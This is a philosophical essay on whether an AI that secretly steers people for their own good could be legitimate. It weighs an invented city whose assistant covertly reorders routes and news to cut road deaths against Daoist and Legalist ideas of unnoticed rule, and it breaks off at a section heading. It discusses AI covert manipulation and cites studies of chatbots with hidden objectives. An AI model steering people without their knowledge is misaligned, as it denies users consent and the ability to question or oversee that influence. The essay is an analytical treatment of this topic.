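# Unnoticed benevolent steering by AI and the conflict with transparency and consent

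## What it means to be steered without noticing

Unnoticed benevolent steering is influence that improves people's lives without their noticing it. A parent who moves the biscuits to a high shelf does this on a small scale. Advanced AI could do it to whole populations, because people increasingly find their routes, purchases, news and advice through AI systems that determine what appears first. Would anything be wrong if an AI improved people's lives through influence they never noticed? And could such rule be legitimate, meaning that whoever exercised it had a moral right to do so?

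In the ancient Chinese *Daodejing*, a founding text of Daoism, the best ruler is one whom people barely notice. Liberal and democratic thinkers, by contrast, ask that power be public, accountable, and exercised with the consent of the people subject to it.

Steering means influencing what people choose, or what happens to them, in order to bring about a chosen outcome. Influence without such a purpose is not steering, and some of it is unavoidable, since any list has to put something at the top and whatever is there gets chosen more often. This does not make deliberate arrangement innocent, though defenders of nudges sometimes infer that it does. (A nudge is a change in how options are presented that predictably alters choices without removing any option or much changing its cost.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) answers them with an analogy: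 a man on a packed subway car will inevitably bump into other passengers, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes.

Mild steering by AI is already common. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's chatbot, found that over time the chatbot suggested where to take a conversation more often, and more users followed its suggestions. Users could see the suggestions, but they might well have missed the update on OpenAI's servers that made the chatbot offer them more often.

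Seth Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I*, explains why this kind of influence differs from older kinds. Laws and languages shape the lives of millions but change slowly, and no single person controls them. A scheming go-between such as Iago in *Othello* adapts to his victims from moment to moment but can manipulate only a few at a time. The computer systems through which people now deal with one another can influence millions and adapt from moment to moment, and one executive can change them on a whim.

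### An invented city

In an invented example, a million residents of a city use the same AI assistant, which reorders their travel, shopping and news suggestions to reduce road deaths. A driver who asks for the way home first sees a route that avoids a dangerous junction, and then the fastest route, which is two minutes shorter. Late on a Friday, the assistant lists the night bus above driving. It moves winter tyres up the shopping results before a frost, and moves a report of a crash on a local road up the news. It removes no options, and anyone who scrolls down can find them all. The steering reduces yearly road deaths from 40 to 30.

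Each resident's yearly risk of dying on the road drops from 4 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, a change far too small for anyone to notice. Each year, ten people who would otherwise have died survive, and nobody, including the operator, can identify them.

The example has three versions:

- In version 1, the operator tells nobody.
- In version 2, the operator publishes the policy but does not mark individual cases.
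- In version 3, the assistant marks each steered suggestion.

We would need evidence to know whether deaths would still fall to 30 once residents knew. For a first comparison, it helps to assume that deaths fall to 30 in every version, so that the versions differ only in what residents know.

Hidden influence is easier to justify in road safety than in many other areas. Ivanković and Engelen (2019), in *Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness*, treat transparency as a serious condition on what governments may do, yet they accept that a government may paint fake potholes ahead of a dangerous curve without telling drivers, if doing so reliably slows them down. They argue that the lives at stake clearly outweigh the drivers' autonomy. A city would have a weaker case for secretly steering people towards a particular diet or newspaper.

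### What can go unnoticed

Residents in version 1 are unaware of several things. The most basic is that anyone is steering them. They may assume their suggestions are simply ranked by speed or popularity.

A resident who suspects steering may still not know who is doing it. It could be the company that runs the assistant, the city government, or an insurer with money in the scheme. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) lists advertisers, platform operators, model developers and tool providers among the parties that can shape an AI agent's behaviour through contracts, default settings and commercial incentives, without hostile intent. The AI system itself may also be the source. Lazar holds that a system exercises power of its own when it makes decisions that materially affect people and that its designers and operators could not foresee and control. He adds that this does not make the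 system morally responsible.

The aim can stay hidden even when the source is known. A resident might know that the company reorders her suggestions but assume it does so for profit. For an AI system, "aim" can simply mean the outcome that its design or training directs its behaviour towards.

People may also not know the method used to steer them. Ivanković and Engelen list what a government can reveal about a nudge: its time and place, its goal, the technique and its measured effect, and the presumed psychological mechanism. A government can be candid about some of these and vague about others. Ignorance of the method is common and often harmless, and it does not by itself make steering unnoticed. Few drivers, for example, know how engineers time traffic lights.

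Finally, a resident can know all of this in general and still not know that the steering is affecting her now. She has read the policy and approves of it, but she cannot tell whether tonight's route is listed first because it is the quickest or because of the junction.

Steering is unnoticed when the people affected do not perceive that it exists, where it comes from, what it is for, or that it is happening in a particular case. Residents in version 1 perceive none of these, while a resident in version 2 who reads the policy fails to perceive only that the steering is happening in a particular case.

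Noticing also depends on timing and on the person. A driver who brakes for a fake pothole realises a moment later that it was painted on, and the trick may not work on him again at that spot, though it might on another road. Ivanković and Engelen therefore distinguish influence that people detect from influence that they could detect. A letter from the tax office may openly mention that most people have already filed, and some readers will see at once that this is meant to get them to file, while others will file without noticing.

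### Telling people once and telling them every time

Under general disclosure, people learn that a certain kind of steering takes place, but not when it is happening to them. Under case-by-case disclosure, they learn of it each time. Version 2 of the city uses general disclosure, and version 3 uses case-by-case disclosure. The distinction comes from *The Ethics of Nudge* (Bovens, 2008), which uses the terms "type" and "token" interference transparency.

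Bovens imagines a government that tries to reduce obesity with subliminal images, splicing pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme too briefly for viewers to see. Even if the government openly announced its general use of the technique, most people would still be uneasy. Bovens attributes this to viewers' inability to check how the technique is used. Once they had allowed it, they could not notice if the government later spliced in advertisements for itself before an election.

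Bovens requires only that a watchful person could recognise each instance of such a technique, identify the intention behind it and blow the whistle. The canteen meets this condition, but the subliminal images do not. He does not require every canteen to put up a placard explaining why the fruit comes first. Such techniques "work best in the dark", he writes, so a placard might defeat the purpose.

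The city assistant is harder to classify. Everyone in a canteen queue can see the whole counter, but a resident sees only a list made for her, with no unsteered list to compare it with. She might learn something by asking a neighbour to request the same route, but their lists could differ for many other reasons. So although version 2 is open about its policy, it may not let a watchful resident notice when she is being steered, as Bovens requires.

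Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built and tested a chat interface for case-by-case disclosure. It flags manipulative messages turn by turn, highlights the wording and names the hidden incentive behind it. In the experiment, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Those who saw the disclosures shifted their beliefs towards that objective 78% less than those who did not. Because the objective was harmful, the result applies only partly to the city, where residents might be glad of the help once they knew about it.

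A label can also steer people. The tool in *AI Watchdog* (2026) warns users about manipulative patterns while they talk to an AI system. In one condition, its warnings made participants less compliant, although they reported no greater awareness of manipulation. A marker in version 3 might likewise change what residents choose without much improving their understanding of what is happening.

### Neighbouring ideas

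Saving ten lives a year is a good result, but it does not obviously confer legitimacy, the moral right to exercise power over others. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), David Estlund calls it a fallacy to move from "I am right about what the law should be" to "I should rule". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the philosopher Philip Pettit similarly holds that a state can secure a just social order and still be illegitimate if it imposes that order in the wrong way. Simmons complains in *Justification and Legitimacy* (2012) that contemporary philosophers usually treat justifying a state and showing that it is legitimate as the same task. Some do so on principle, defining legitimacy as a minimum of justice.

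Legitimacy also differs from people's belief in it, although the sociologist Max Weber used the word to mean that belief. All million residents could trust the operator and still be wrong about its right to steer them. In version 1, they have no beliefs about the steering.

Influence works differently from authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority*, most theorists think political authorities issue directives that give people reasons to act, usually by placing them under a duty. An expert's advice creates no such duty, and a layman is free to ignore it. The assistant gives residents no commands, so they have nothing to obey or disobey.

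Lazar uses a thought experiment to argue that questions about a right to rule can arise even where nobody gives orders. He imagines Pre-Emptopolis, an online world where people spend most of their time and whose designers have made every forbidden act impossible. Nobody there can steal or assault anyone, so the place needs no laws or threats, and a duty to obey would make no difference. One can still ask what gives the designers the right to decide which acts are possible. (Lazar calls this right "authority" but notes that most political philosophers call it legitimacy.) The city assistant is much gentler because it leaves every option in place, but it too can govern without giving an order.

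Paternalism means interfering with or influencing people for their own good without their agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the person need not object and may simply be unaware of what someone is doing to him. The city fits this description only in part, because the safer route may protect a cyclist rather than the driver who takes it.

Manipulation is a means of influence that bypasses or subverts a person's own judgement. Philosophers dispute whether it must be hidden, since a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone may be manipulating them but conceals nothing. A law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets is paternalistic but not manipulative, while a swindler manipulates his victim without caring about the victim's good.

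Whether the city's steering counts as manipulation depends on the definition. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often define manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. That covers version 1 and quite possibly version 2, where residents do not know when they are being steered. Smith and colleagues define AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. Version 1 also fits this definition, but version 2 seems not to, because the operator has published the objective. The safety report acknowledges that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) treats any process that bypasses reasoning or consent as ethically problematic, even when the goal is desirable.

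Last, steering can be unobtrusive without being secret. On some sharp bends, road engineers paint the lane lines closer together than usual so that drivers feel they are going faster than they are and slow down. Few drivers think about the lines, but anyone can measure the spacing, and a driver who asked the highway department about it could get an answer. Steering is secret when someone conceals it so that asking and looking would not reveal it. In version 2, each instance of steering is unobtrusive, but the policy is public. In version 1, the operator's silence could be an oversight or deliberate concealment, and a resident has no way to find out which.

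The Daoist and liberal democratic traditions seem to judge version 1 differently because they interpret the residents' ignorance in opposite ways. To a Daoist, it can look like a sign of good rule, since nobody issues orders or demands gratitude and people go about their lives more safely. On a liberal democratic view, residents who don't know they are being steered can't question the aim, refuse the arrangement or replace the people who run it.

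## The ruler people barely notice in the Daodejing

The *Daodejing* is a book of about five thousand Chinese characters, much of it rhymed, in 81 short chapters. It is also called the *Laozi*, after its supposed author, the "Old Master". Chinese tradition makes him an older contemporary of Confucius, which would date the book to about 500 BCE, but many modern scholars doubt that one person wrote it, and some doubt that Laozi existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laozi*, people probably began writing down separate collections of his sayings in the later fifth century BCE, and the book had more or less its final form by the middle of the third. China was then divided into warring states, and thinkers competed to advise their rulers. Much of the *Daodejing* reads as such advice. Fischer (2023), in *The Annotated Laozi*, is less sure about the audience and suggests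 that the author may have wanted to make rulers less aggressive, to help individuals find their place in the cosmos, or both. The political chapters, at least, are most naturally read as addressed to the ruler. They explain how to govern without attracting notice, and they do not address the people he governs.

### Chapter 17, line by line

Chapter 17 opens by ranking four kinds of ruler from best to worst. The people know that the best one exists. They love and praise the second, fear the third, and despise the last. It is surprising that the loved and praised ruler comes only second, since most rulers would be delighted to be loved and praised.

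Chen (2020), in *The Annotated Critical Laozi*, links the beloved ruler with government by virtue and the feared one with government by law and punishment. Chen does not object to virtue itself, but he thinks that if a ruler has to keep comforting his people, somebody must already be hurting or neglecting them.

The oldest surviving manuscript, written on bamboo slips found in a tomb of about 300 BCE at Guodian in central China, supports this explanation. In it, chapter 17 runs straight into what is now chapter 18, and Henricks (2000), in *The Tao Te Ching*, translates the word joining them as "therefore". According to chapter 18, people start to talk of humanity and righteousness once they have rejected the great Way (*dao*, the course that nature and good government both follow), of filial piety once families quarrel, and of upright officials once the state is in chaos. Love for a kind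 ruler fits the same pattern, since people praise what they have lacked.

According to the next line, where trust is insufficient, there will be distrust. On Chen's reading, the ruler's own credibility fails first. His people then stop believing him, and he turns to coercion and falls in the ranking. On this reading, the chapter is awkward support for a ruler who deceives people for their own good, because he would lose his credibility if they found out.

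The best ruler is also hesitant, or perhaps leisurely (the manuscripts and their readers differ over the adjective), and he treats words as valuable. Chen quotes the twentieth-century scholar Jiang Xichang, who takes "words" to mean decrees, laws and policies. So the ruler gives few orders, but the line leaves open how much he tells people about what he is doing. When the work is complete, the common people remark that it was *ziran*, "self-so".

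### Do the people know he exists?

In most copies the opening line reads 下知有之, "those below know he exists", but in some it reads 不知有之, "they do not know he exists". The characters for "below" (下) and "not" (不) differ by a single stroke. James Legge's Victorian translation, which *Tao-te ching commentary* reprints, follows the second reading, so generations of English readers have read that the people did not know their ruler existed.

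The early evidence all supports the other reading, 下 ("below"). It appears in the Chinese Text Project's transcriptions of the Guodian slips (*郭店*) and of a silk manuscript from a Mawangdui tomb sealed in 168 BCE (*老子甲道經*). The received text, which comes down with a commentary by the third-century philosopher Wang Bi, also has 下, but it is weaker evidence than the tomb manuscripts and would prove little on its own. Wagner (2003) points out in *A Chinese Reading of the Daodejing* that the earliest surviving edition of Wang Bi's version dates from 1445. He also counts 79 passages where Wang Bi's commentary implies different wording from the text printed above it.

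Chen lists six editions with "not", those of Wu Cheng (who died in 1333), Deng Qi, Jiao Hong, Zhou Rudi, Pan Jingguan and the founding emperor of the Ming dynasty. Those that he dates come from the Yuan and Ming dynasties, some 1,600 years or more after the Guodian slips. Chen finds "not knowing" the more profound reading and thinks it suits the people's closing remark, but he prints "below" because the oldest copy has it. Yet when he sums up the chapter's ideal, he writes that people would hardly know who the ruler was, and quotes the words he rejected.

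Even the older reading is usually stronger in translation than in Chinese. In Henricks's translation, people "simply" know that the ruler is there, and in Chen's paraphrase, they know "only" that he exists. The Chinese line has no word for either adverb. Translators reasonably infer it from the contrast with rulers who inspire love or fear.

The two readings differ considerably in how much secrecy they allow. On the older reading, people know that somebody rules them but don't notice most of the ruling. This falls well short of general disclosure, since people can know they have a king without knowing any of his policies. But it does rule out version 1 of the invented city, where residents have no idea that anyone is steering them. Version 1 fits the later reading, and it fits the view of the fourteenth-century commentator Wu Cheng even better. His sage lets people receive favours without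 being aware of them, so that each can be content with life, which is very close to unnoticed benevolent steering.

The ruler does not hide in either reading, however. The opening line could be describing a ruler people fail to notice because he conceals what he does, or one they fail to notice because he does so little.

### "Self-so"

*Ziran* joins the words for "self" and "so", and describes whatever is so of itself, without anyone making it so. Chen quotes the scholar Che Zai, who found that all five uses of the word in the *Daodejing* refer to a condition that is free of human interference and is as it is without anyone knowing why. None of them refers to the natural world, as the word does in modern Chinese.

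Translators disagree about what "self-so" describes in the people's closing remark. Henricks applies it to events ("These things happened all on their own!") and Legge to the people ("We are as we are, of ourselves!"). In Chen's paraphrase, the people observe that they have always been this way. A popular English rendering, "we did it ourselves", goes further than any of these by giving the people credit, whereas something that happens by itself is nobody's achievement. If an AI had arranged the outcome, the people might not deserve that credit.

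There is also some doubt about who "we" are. The pronoun, *wo*, can mean "we", "I" or "me". In the Guodian copy the verb before it is *yue*, which introduces speech, so the people are most naturally read as talking about themselves or their affairs. The Mawangdui and received texts have *wei*, which can mean "say" or "call", so the line could also be translated "the people all call me self-so", with the ruler as the speaker. On that reading, which the Guodian verb counts against, the people would be describing his way of governing and so would have noticed it.

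Zheng Kai (2021), in *《老子》新知*, presents the Daodejing's political idea as a pair: the sage practises non-action, and the people are self-so. He also finds a second, more autocratic line of thought in the Daodejing, in which the Way is master over things. Non-action, *wuwei*, still allows some action. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes it as the opposite of action driven by self-serving desire, and notes that some translators prefer "non-coercive action".

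Chapter 64 draws a fine line between helping things and acting on them. Half of the chapter appears twice among the Guodian slips, in slightly different words. According to *Representation of Daoist Knowledge Based on Philological Readings* (2025), Henricks takes this as a sign that the slips derive from several originals. In both versions the sage can help all things to be what they are of themselves, but he "cannot" act on them in one and "dare not" in the other. So he may help things as long as he does not make them what they are. In this sense, a gardener helps a bean plant by watering it, but not by tugging at the stem to make it taller.

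### How doing less might produce order

The reasoning starts with the ruler's desire for wealth and power, which leads to wars, heavy taxes and cruel punishments that make his people suffer. If he could rid himself of that desire, much disorder would never begin.

The ruler's interventions also change how people behave, often for the worse. In chapter 57, more taboos bring more rebellion, and more sharp weapons bring more confusion. The series ends, in the received text, with thieves multiplying as laws and decrees multiply, which readers often quote as the Daoist verdict on legislation. The Guodian copy has a different word, which Henricks translates as "exemplary goods", so thieves multiply as more fine things go on display. In this version, when a ruler shows people what is worth having, they compete for it, and some steal it.

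Evasion appears most clearly in the *Zhuangzi*, the other great early Daoist book. In its seventh chapter, a man repeats the theory that if a ruler devises rules and standards, everyone will obey and improve. Jieyu, the "madman" of Chu, calls this sham virtue. He says that birds fly high to avoid arrows, and mice dig deep under the sacred mound where nobody can smoke them out. People are at least as clever as mice, so they will find ways to evade the ruler's rules.

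Rewarding virtue encourages people to fake it. The received chapter 18 includes a line about great hypocrisy arising along with cleverness. The Guodian copy lacks this line, and Chen thinks later followers of Zhuangzi added it, but even the Guodian version of chapter 19 calls for giving up hypocrisy and deceit. Kindness has a drawback too. In Henricks's translation of chapter 13, favour is really a kind of disgrace, because whoever receives it becomes dependent and can lose it again.

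The best-known image of restraint is in chapter 60, which compares governing a large country to cooking a small fish. The usual explanation is that a small fish falls apart if the cook keeps turning it. The *Hanfeizi*, which contains the earliest surviving commentary on the *Daodejing*, applies this to rulers who keep changing the law. On that interpretation, a state may have laws as long as the ruler doesn't keep changing them.

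In chapter 57, the sage says that when the ruler holds back, the people prosper, transform, become upright and live simply, each time "on their own" (*zi*, the same word as in *ziran*). None of this explains how the ruler knows what to leave alone and what to help with. Chapter 49 gives a partial answer. The sage has no fixed mind of his own and takes the people's mind as his. He is good to people whether or not they are good, and trusts them whether or not they are trustworthy, apparently hoping that goodness and trust will spread.

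In chapter 66 the ruler governs from below, as the sea receives every stream by lying lower than they do. He speaks humbly and puts himself last, so people do not feel his weight although he is above them, and the whole world is glad to push him forward. Of these chapters, this one comes closest to describing popular approval, which requires people to know who he is.

In chapter 7 of the *Zhuangzi*, Laozi appears as a character and describes a more elusive ruler, the enlightened king. His achievements cover the world but seem not to be his own. His influence reaches everything, yet the people do not depend on him. Nobody mentions his name, and he lets each thing find its own satisfaction. Unlike the cook who leaves the fish alone, this king has evidently done a great deal, but people do not trace it to him.

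### The argument and its weak points

Together, these chapters form an argument for unobtrusive rule. Each step below is paired with the objection to it that seems strongest.

1. Frequent, visible intervention makes people contend, evade, pretend and depend. The trouble is that chapter 57 may have cause and effect the wrong way round. A state with many thieves passes many laws against theft, so prohibitions and disorder would go together even if the prohibitions helped. Some visible rules also work with very little resentment, such as the rule about which side of the road to drive on. A Daoist can reply that only excessive intervention does harm, but then needs some way of telling how much is excessive.

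2. People whom the ruler leaves alone will order their own lives well. The *Daodejing* itself contains reasons for doubt. In chapter 37, after all things have transformed on their own, desires may still arise, and the ruler must then quell them with "nameless" simplicity. Chapter 64 includes advice to establish order before disorder appears. So self-ordering needs some upkeep. It can also fail when everyone behaves sensibly: each driver in the city has good reason to take the quick way home, and together they send a stream of traffic through a dangerous junction.

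3. A ruler with no aims of his own will pursue what the people want. But being unselfish does not tell him what they want, and chapter 49 offers no procedure for finding out. "The people's mind" is also not one mind. Some residents of the city would happily give up two minutes for a slightly safer drive, and others would not. A ruler who adopts the people's view as his own still has to decide which people's. In the received text the chapter ends with the sage treating everyone as children, which hardly suggests that he will ask them.

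4. If people barely notice their ruler and do not complain, he is ruling well. Here the absence of complaint has to show the absence of harm, and it cannot. Suppose the city's assistant had a fault and raised yearly road deaths from 40 to 50. Each resident's risk would go from 4 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000, and nobody would notice that any more than they notice the improvement. The city would be just as quiet. People also get used to bad conditions, and those who think their lives are self-so have nobody to complain about. Chen illustrates the Daoist ideal with an old song in which a man beating the ground asks what the sovereign's power has to do with him. He could sing it just as cheerfully if the sovereign had quietly diverted half the river. Chapter 17 does exclude silence that comes from fear, since the feared ruler ranks third, but it offers no way to tell contentment from ignorance.

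5. Therefore the best rule is unobtrusive. Even if everything before it were true, this would be ambiguous between a ruler who does less and a ruler who does as much as ever where nobody can see. Some of the harms in the argument do depend on people noticing. A bird does not fly higher to escape an arrow it cannot see, and residents who knew nothing of the city's steering would not try to evade it. For those harms, hiding an intervention could work as well as dropping it. Other harms do not depend on notice at all. The small fish falls apart from too much turning, whether or not anyone is watching the cook. If governing is like that, an assistant that adjusts a million people's choices every day is a long way from non-action, however little they feel it.

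## Whether the Daoist ruler leaves people alone or controls them in secret

Three chapters of the *Daodejing* make it hard to believe that people overlook the best ruler simply because he does so little. In chapter 3 he keeps them without knowledge or desires, in chapter 36 he keeps the state's "sharp implements" out of their sight, and in chapter 65 he chooses not to enlighten them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list of chapters on the Guodian slips includes chapter 17 but none of these three, so the harsher material could be later. This is weak evidence, because the slips cover fewer than half of the 81 chapters and may be a selection from a longer book.

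### What the ruler keeps from the people

Chapter 3 starts mildly, with more advice against tempting people by prizing rare goods or honouring the worthy. It then describes how the ruler changes the people themselves. *State Maternalism* (Flavel and Hall, 2020) quotes a translation in which sage rulers "empty" people's hearts and minds and fill their stomachs. Philip Ivanhoe translates the same verb as "opening" their hearts, nearly the opposite. In his version the sages also weaken people's commitments, strengthen their bones, and make sure they have neither knowledge nor desires. *Minimal State Taoism* (Irwin, 2016) uses a softer translation, in which the sage leads people "away from knowing and wanting".

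Defenders of a gentle reading can say that the desires meant here are excessive ones. Ivanhoe thinks the book treats people's natural desires as modest, and a full stomach would satisfy most of them. The gentle reading fits the next line less well, where the sage makes sure that those who do have knowledge "do not dare to act". People who do not dare to act are afraid, and chapter 17 ranks the feared ruler third.

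Chapter 36 ends by advising that fish should stay in deep pools and that nobody should show the people the state's sharp implements. Ivanhoe leaves the phrase ambiguous because the implements might be weapons, ministers, labour-saving tools or even the Daoist sage. The same phrase occurs in chapter 57, where a state becomes more benighted as its people have more sharp implements. If it means the same in both places, the implements are things that ordinary people could own and misuse. The ruler would then be keeping temptation away from them rather than hiding his own methods.

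The opening of chapter 36 is more sinister. In Ivanhoe's translation, whoever intends to weaken something must first strengthen it, and whoever intends to steal from it must first provide for it. The word "intend" makes these lines read like a plan for catching a victim off guard, though some readers take them to describe how things turn into their opposites, as the moon wanes once it is full.

The dispute is sharpest over chapter 65. In James Legge's version of Laozi's *Tao Te Ching*, the ancients who were skilled in the Way used it "not to enlighten the people, but rather to make them simple and ignorant". The translation that Irwin uses has them leaving people "dull", and in Chen's paraphrase they enabled people to be sincere. A ruler who leaves people dull is only refraining from interfering, but one who makes them ignorant takes something from them. The Chinese word is *yu*, which ordinarily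 means "foolish" or "stupid" but is used here as a verb, and this suggests "make" rather than "leave".

Chen thinks later generations were wrong to find a policy of keeping people ignorant here. The commentator Wang Bi explained *yu* as holding to what is genuine and following what is naturally so. In chapter 20 the speaker says that he has a fool's heart, so the sage would want for others only the simplicity he has cultivated in himself. Chapter 65 also calls rule by cleverness a misfortune for the state. Irwin, following the scholar Wing-tsit Chan, takes this to rule out deceit and rejects the eleventh-century Confucian Cheng Yi's charge that Laozi taught tricks.

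Yet chapter 65 recommends keeping people simple because knowledgeable people are hard to govern, which is more the ruler's problem than theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia says the advice may be quite literal and would have been ordinary politics. The chapter seems to condemn rulers who scheme, but people kept as simple as it advises would be unlikely to notice if a ruler did.

### The ruler who hides his tastes

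Han Fei, a thinker of the third century BCE, had no such objection to schemes. He belonged to the Legalists, who wanted to govern through strict laws, rewards and punishments, and he turned non-action into a technique for managing officials. In *The Way of the Ruler*, a chapter of the *Hanfeizi*, he warns that if a ruler reveals his desires, his ministers will put on an act to please him. If the ruler discards his likes and dislikes, he says, they will show what they are really like.

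Another chapter, *The Two Handles*, gives cautionary examples. King Ling of Chu liked slim waists, so many people in his state half-starved themselves. The king of Yue admired valour, so many of his subjects readily risked death. Duke Huan of Qi guarded his women jealously, and the courtier Shudiao, knowing this, castrated himself to be put in charge of them.

The ruler gives no hint of what he wants to hear, so a minister must commit to a proposal without knowing which one will please him. The ruler then compares what the minister promised with what he achieved, and rewards or punishes him accordingly. The ruler appears to do almost nothing. *The Call Is Coming from Inside the House* (Sinsheimer, 2019) quotes a passage in which the enlightened ruler "reposes in nonaction above, and below his ministers tremble with fear".

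Han Fei's school also interpreted the sharp implements of chapter 36. A chapter of the *Hanfeizi* that illustrates Laozi's sayings identifies them as reward and punishment. If a ruler lets his ministers see that he means to reward someone, one of them will present the reward as his own favour and get the gratitude.

Han Fei aims this concealment at ministers. According to another passage in the *Hanfeizi*, the ruler should publish the law to everyone and keep only his technique secret. An ordinary subject would therefore know the rules and the penalty for breaking them, which is more than residents know in version 1 of the invented city.

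Sinsheimer calls the Legalists' use of Daoism a hijacking. He quotes the translator Burton Watson's explanation that the Legalists had rejected religion and morality, so they needed other language to glorify the ruler and took it from the Daoist sage. Much of the borrowing does seem to be only in the wording. Han Fei tells the ruler both to hide his desires and to discard them, but hiding them is enough for his purposes because ministers can react only to what they see. It would not be enough for Laozi, who blames war and heavy taxes on the ruler's desires, because a ruler who hides his greed can still tax heavily.

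### Three in the morning

In the second chapter of the *Zhuangzi*, a monkey keeper tells his monkeys that they will get three nuts in the morning and four in the evening. They are furious, so he offers them four in the morning and three in the evening instead, and they are delighted. Both offers total seven nuts a day, so the new one doesn't require him to give them any more.

Zhuangzi uses the story to describe thinkers who wear themselves out insisting that all things are one, without realising that things are the same anyway. He does not offer it as advice on government. The sage, like the keeper, can go along with either side of a quarrel and stay calm, which Zhuangzi calls "walking two roads".

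This keeper may not be manipulating anyone. He announces both offers aloud, so the monkeys have what they need to work out that the total is the same. They may not be foolish either, since an animal that wakes up hungry has a decent reason to want the extra nut at breakfast. On this view, the keeper proposed an arrangement, found that it upset the monkeys, and changed it without making anyone worse off. He accommodated them, like the sage of chapter 49, who takes the people's mind as his own.

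The *Liezi*, a Daoist collection that many scholars date to about 300 CE, adds a motive to the story. The keeper loves his monkeys and has cut his own family's food to feed them, but he is running short and has to ration them. Afraid that they will stop obeying him, he decides to trick them. Suppose they had been getting eight nuts a day (the *Liezi* gives no figure). If he had simply announced seven, they might have noticed the missing nut. Instead he offers three in the morning and four in the evening, waits for the uproar, and then gives way with four and three. The monkeys lie down content because they compare the second offer with the first instead of with their old ration. The stated moral is that sages use their wisdom to cage the foolish crowd, just as the keeper used his to cage the monkeys.

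This counts as manipulation by most definitions, since the trick works by drawing attention away from the cut. The keeper also means well. He may really have no more nuts, and rioting would not get the monkeys any. But if they had known about the shortage, they could have gone foraging, and he has taken that choice away without their noticing.

Like Zhuangzi's keeper, the city's assistant only changes the order of things and removes nothing. But a driver who takes the first route on the list gives up two minutes without knowing it, a small loss of the kind the *Liezi*'s keeper conceals.

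### Anarchist, nightwatchman or mother

Modern scholars disagree about whether the sage of the *Daodejing* governs at all. Roger Ames (1983) tested Daoism against four marks of anarchism: a view of the person that supports individual freedom, a rejection of coercive authority, the prospect of a society without such authority, and a method for getting there. Flavel and Hall report that he found all four, with some qualifications. He pictures society as an organism whose parts shape one another, with a ruler who merely orchestrates what people are already inclined to do. Alquiros's *Dào Dé Jīng* quotes a later commentary in which Ames and David Hall find an "anarchistic political order" even in chapter 65.

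Flavel and Hall object that Ames relies on other Daoist books, especially the *Huainanzi*, a compendium from the second century BCE. When the *Daodejing* mentions self-realisation, it is almost always the ruler's. They make a similar complaint about John Rapp (2012), who interprets the older books through openly anarchist Daoists of later centuries. Rapp holds that these thinkers only highlighted ideas already in the older books, but whether those ideas were there is the point in dispute.

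Of the anarchist readings, John P. Clark's leaves the least room for secret steering. In an essay on The Anarchist Library, he argues that the sage neither imposes his authority on anyone nor uses it to manipulate. In his view, the sage has authority only if people see how he lives and freely choose to do likewise. This fits awkwardly with chapter 17, because people can hardly follow the example of a ruler they barely notice.

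Alex Feldt (2010) argues against all of this from the meaning of "ruler". A ruler must have subjects, and he rules them only if he can force them to act when necessary. So even a ruler who practises non-action must keep the power to coerce. Feldt adds that an anarchist author could have called rulers illegitimate, whereas the *Daodejing* presupposes a single ruler. He suggests that this ruler stays passive himself while his ministers govern from day to day, but changes policy when things go wrong.

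Flavel and Hall reply that no passage describes ministers coercing people on the sage's behalf. The sage of chapter 10 rears things without possessing or commanding them. The unused weapons in chapter 80 seem to concern neighbouring states and may be mentioned only to show that nobody needs them. Above all, Feldt's definition assumes that ruling requires the ability to use force, which the *Daodejing* denies.

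The invented city suggests that they are right about the definition. Its assistant changes what a million people do, though it cannot force any of them to do anything. But this doesn't show that the Daoist ruler leaves people alone, because a ruler can evidently give up force and still keep control.

Flavel and Hall accept something close to that conclusion. They call the *Daodejing*'s ideal "maternalism": the ruler nourishes people and lets them grow, without punishments or open interference, while managing them in ways they do not knowingly take part in. They think this requires some concealment. Part of their evidence is thin. They cite chapter 22, where the sage does not show himself, but in Ivanhoe's translation the neighbouring lines are about not bragging or boasting, so the passage seems to be about modesty. They also cite the speaker of chapter 20, who gives no sign of himself. This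 is weak evidence of concealment, since he goes on to compare himself to a baby that has not yet learned to smile, and such a baby is not hiding anything.

Libertarians have also read the book as supporting their views. Feldt himself ends by comparing the book's ideal to a "nightwatchman" state, which protects people from force and theft and does little else. Irwin develops the comparison through spontaneous order, the idea that people can coordinate through prices without a planner, since no planner could gather all their knowledge. Sinsheimer calls Laozi arguably the first classical liberal, but grants that Laozi neglected property rights and had no interest in designing institutions. Komarzyca (2019), in *The Tao of Ethics and Politics*, places the early Daoists further left and credits them, especially Zhuangzi, with a deep respect for equal liberty.

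Chapter 57, with its warnings about prohibitions, suits these readings well. Chapter 3 does not, because weakening people's ambitions is not a nightwatchman's role. Irwin answers that the sage merely sets an example of simple living, which people are happy to follow. But in the chapter, the sage himself empties, fills, weakens and strengthens people.

### Arranging the slope

If a Daoist ruler governs without force, he needs another way to get results. The French philosopher and sinologist François Jullien describes one in *The Propensity of Things* (published in French in 1992). He contrasts Greek orators, who had to win over an audience that could vote against them, with Chinese strategists, who arranged a situation so that the result followed from it. His central term is *shi*, the tendency built into a situation, such as the tendency of round boulders at the top of a slope to roll down.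 In Sunzi's *Art of War*, a general leads his troops onto ground with no way out, and they fight fiercely without needing a speech. Jullien calls this a logic of manipulation.

The Swiss sinologist Jean François Billeter attacked this approach in *Contre François Jullien* (2006). He accused Jullien of taking ideas out of their political history to construct a single "Chinese thought", and so passing off imperial ideology as the wisdom of a civilisation. Jullien's contrast between China and Greece is also too simple. Travelling persuaders crowded the courts of China's warring states, and Han Fei wrote a chapter on how difficult persuasion is. The Greeks also admired Odysseus, who tricked the Trojans into dragging the wooden horse into their own city.

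Jullien's contrast is easier to defend as a description of two techniques, both of which people have used in many places. Shaping a situation also doesn't amount to non-action, because Sunzi's general shapes the situation to get a victory he wants, and he puts his soldiers where they may die for it.

### What a Daoist could say about secret steering

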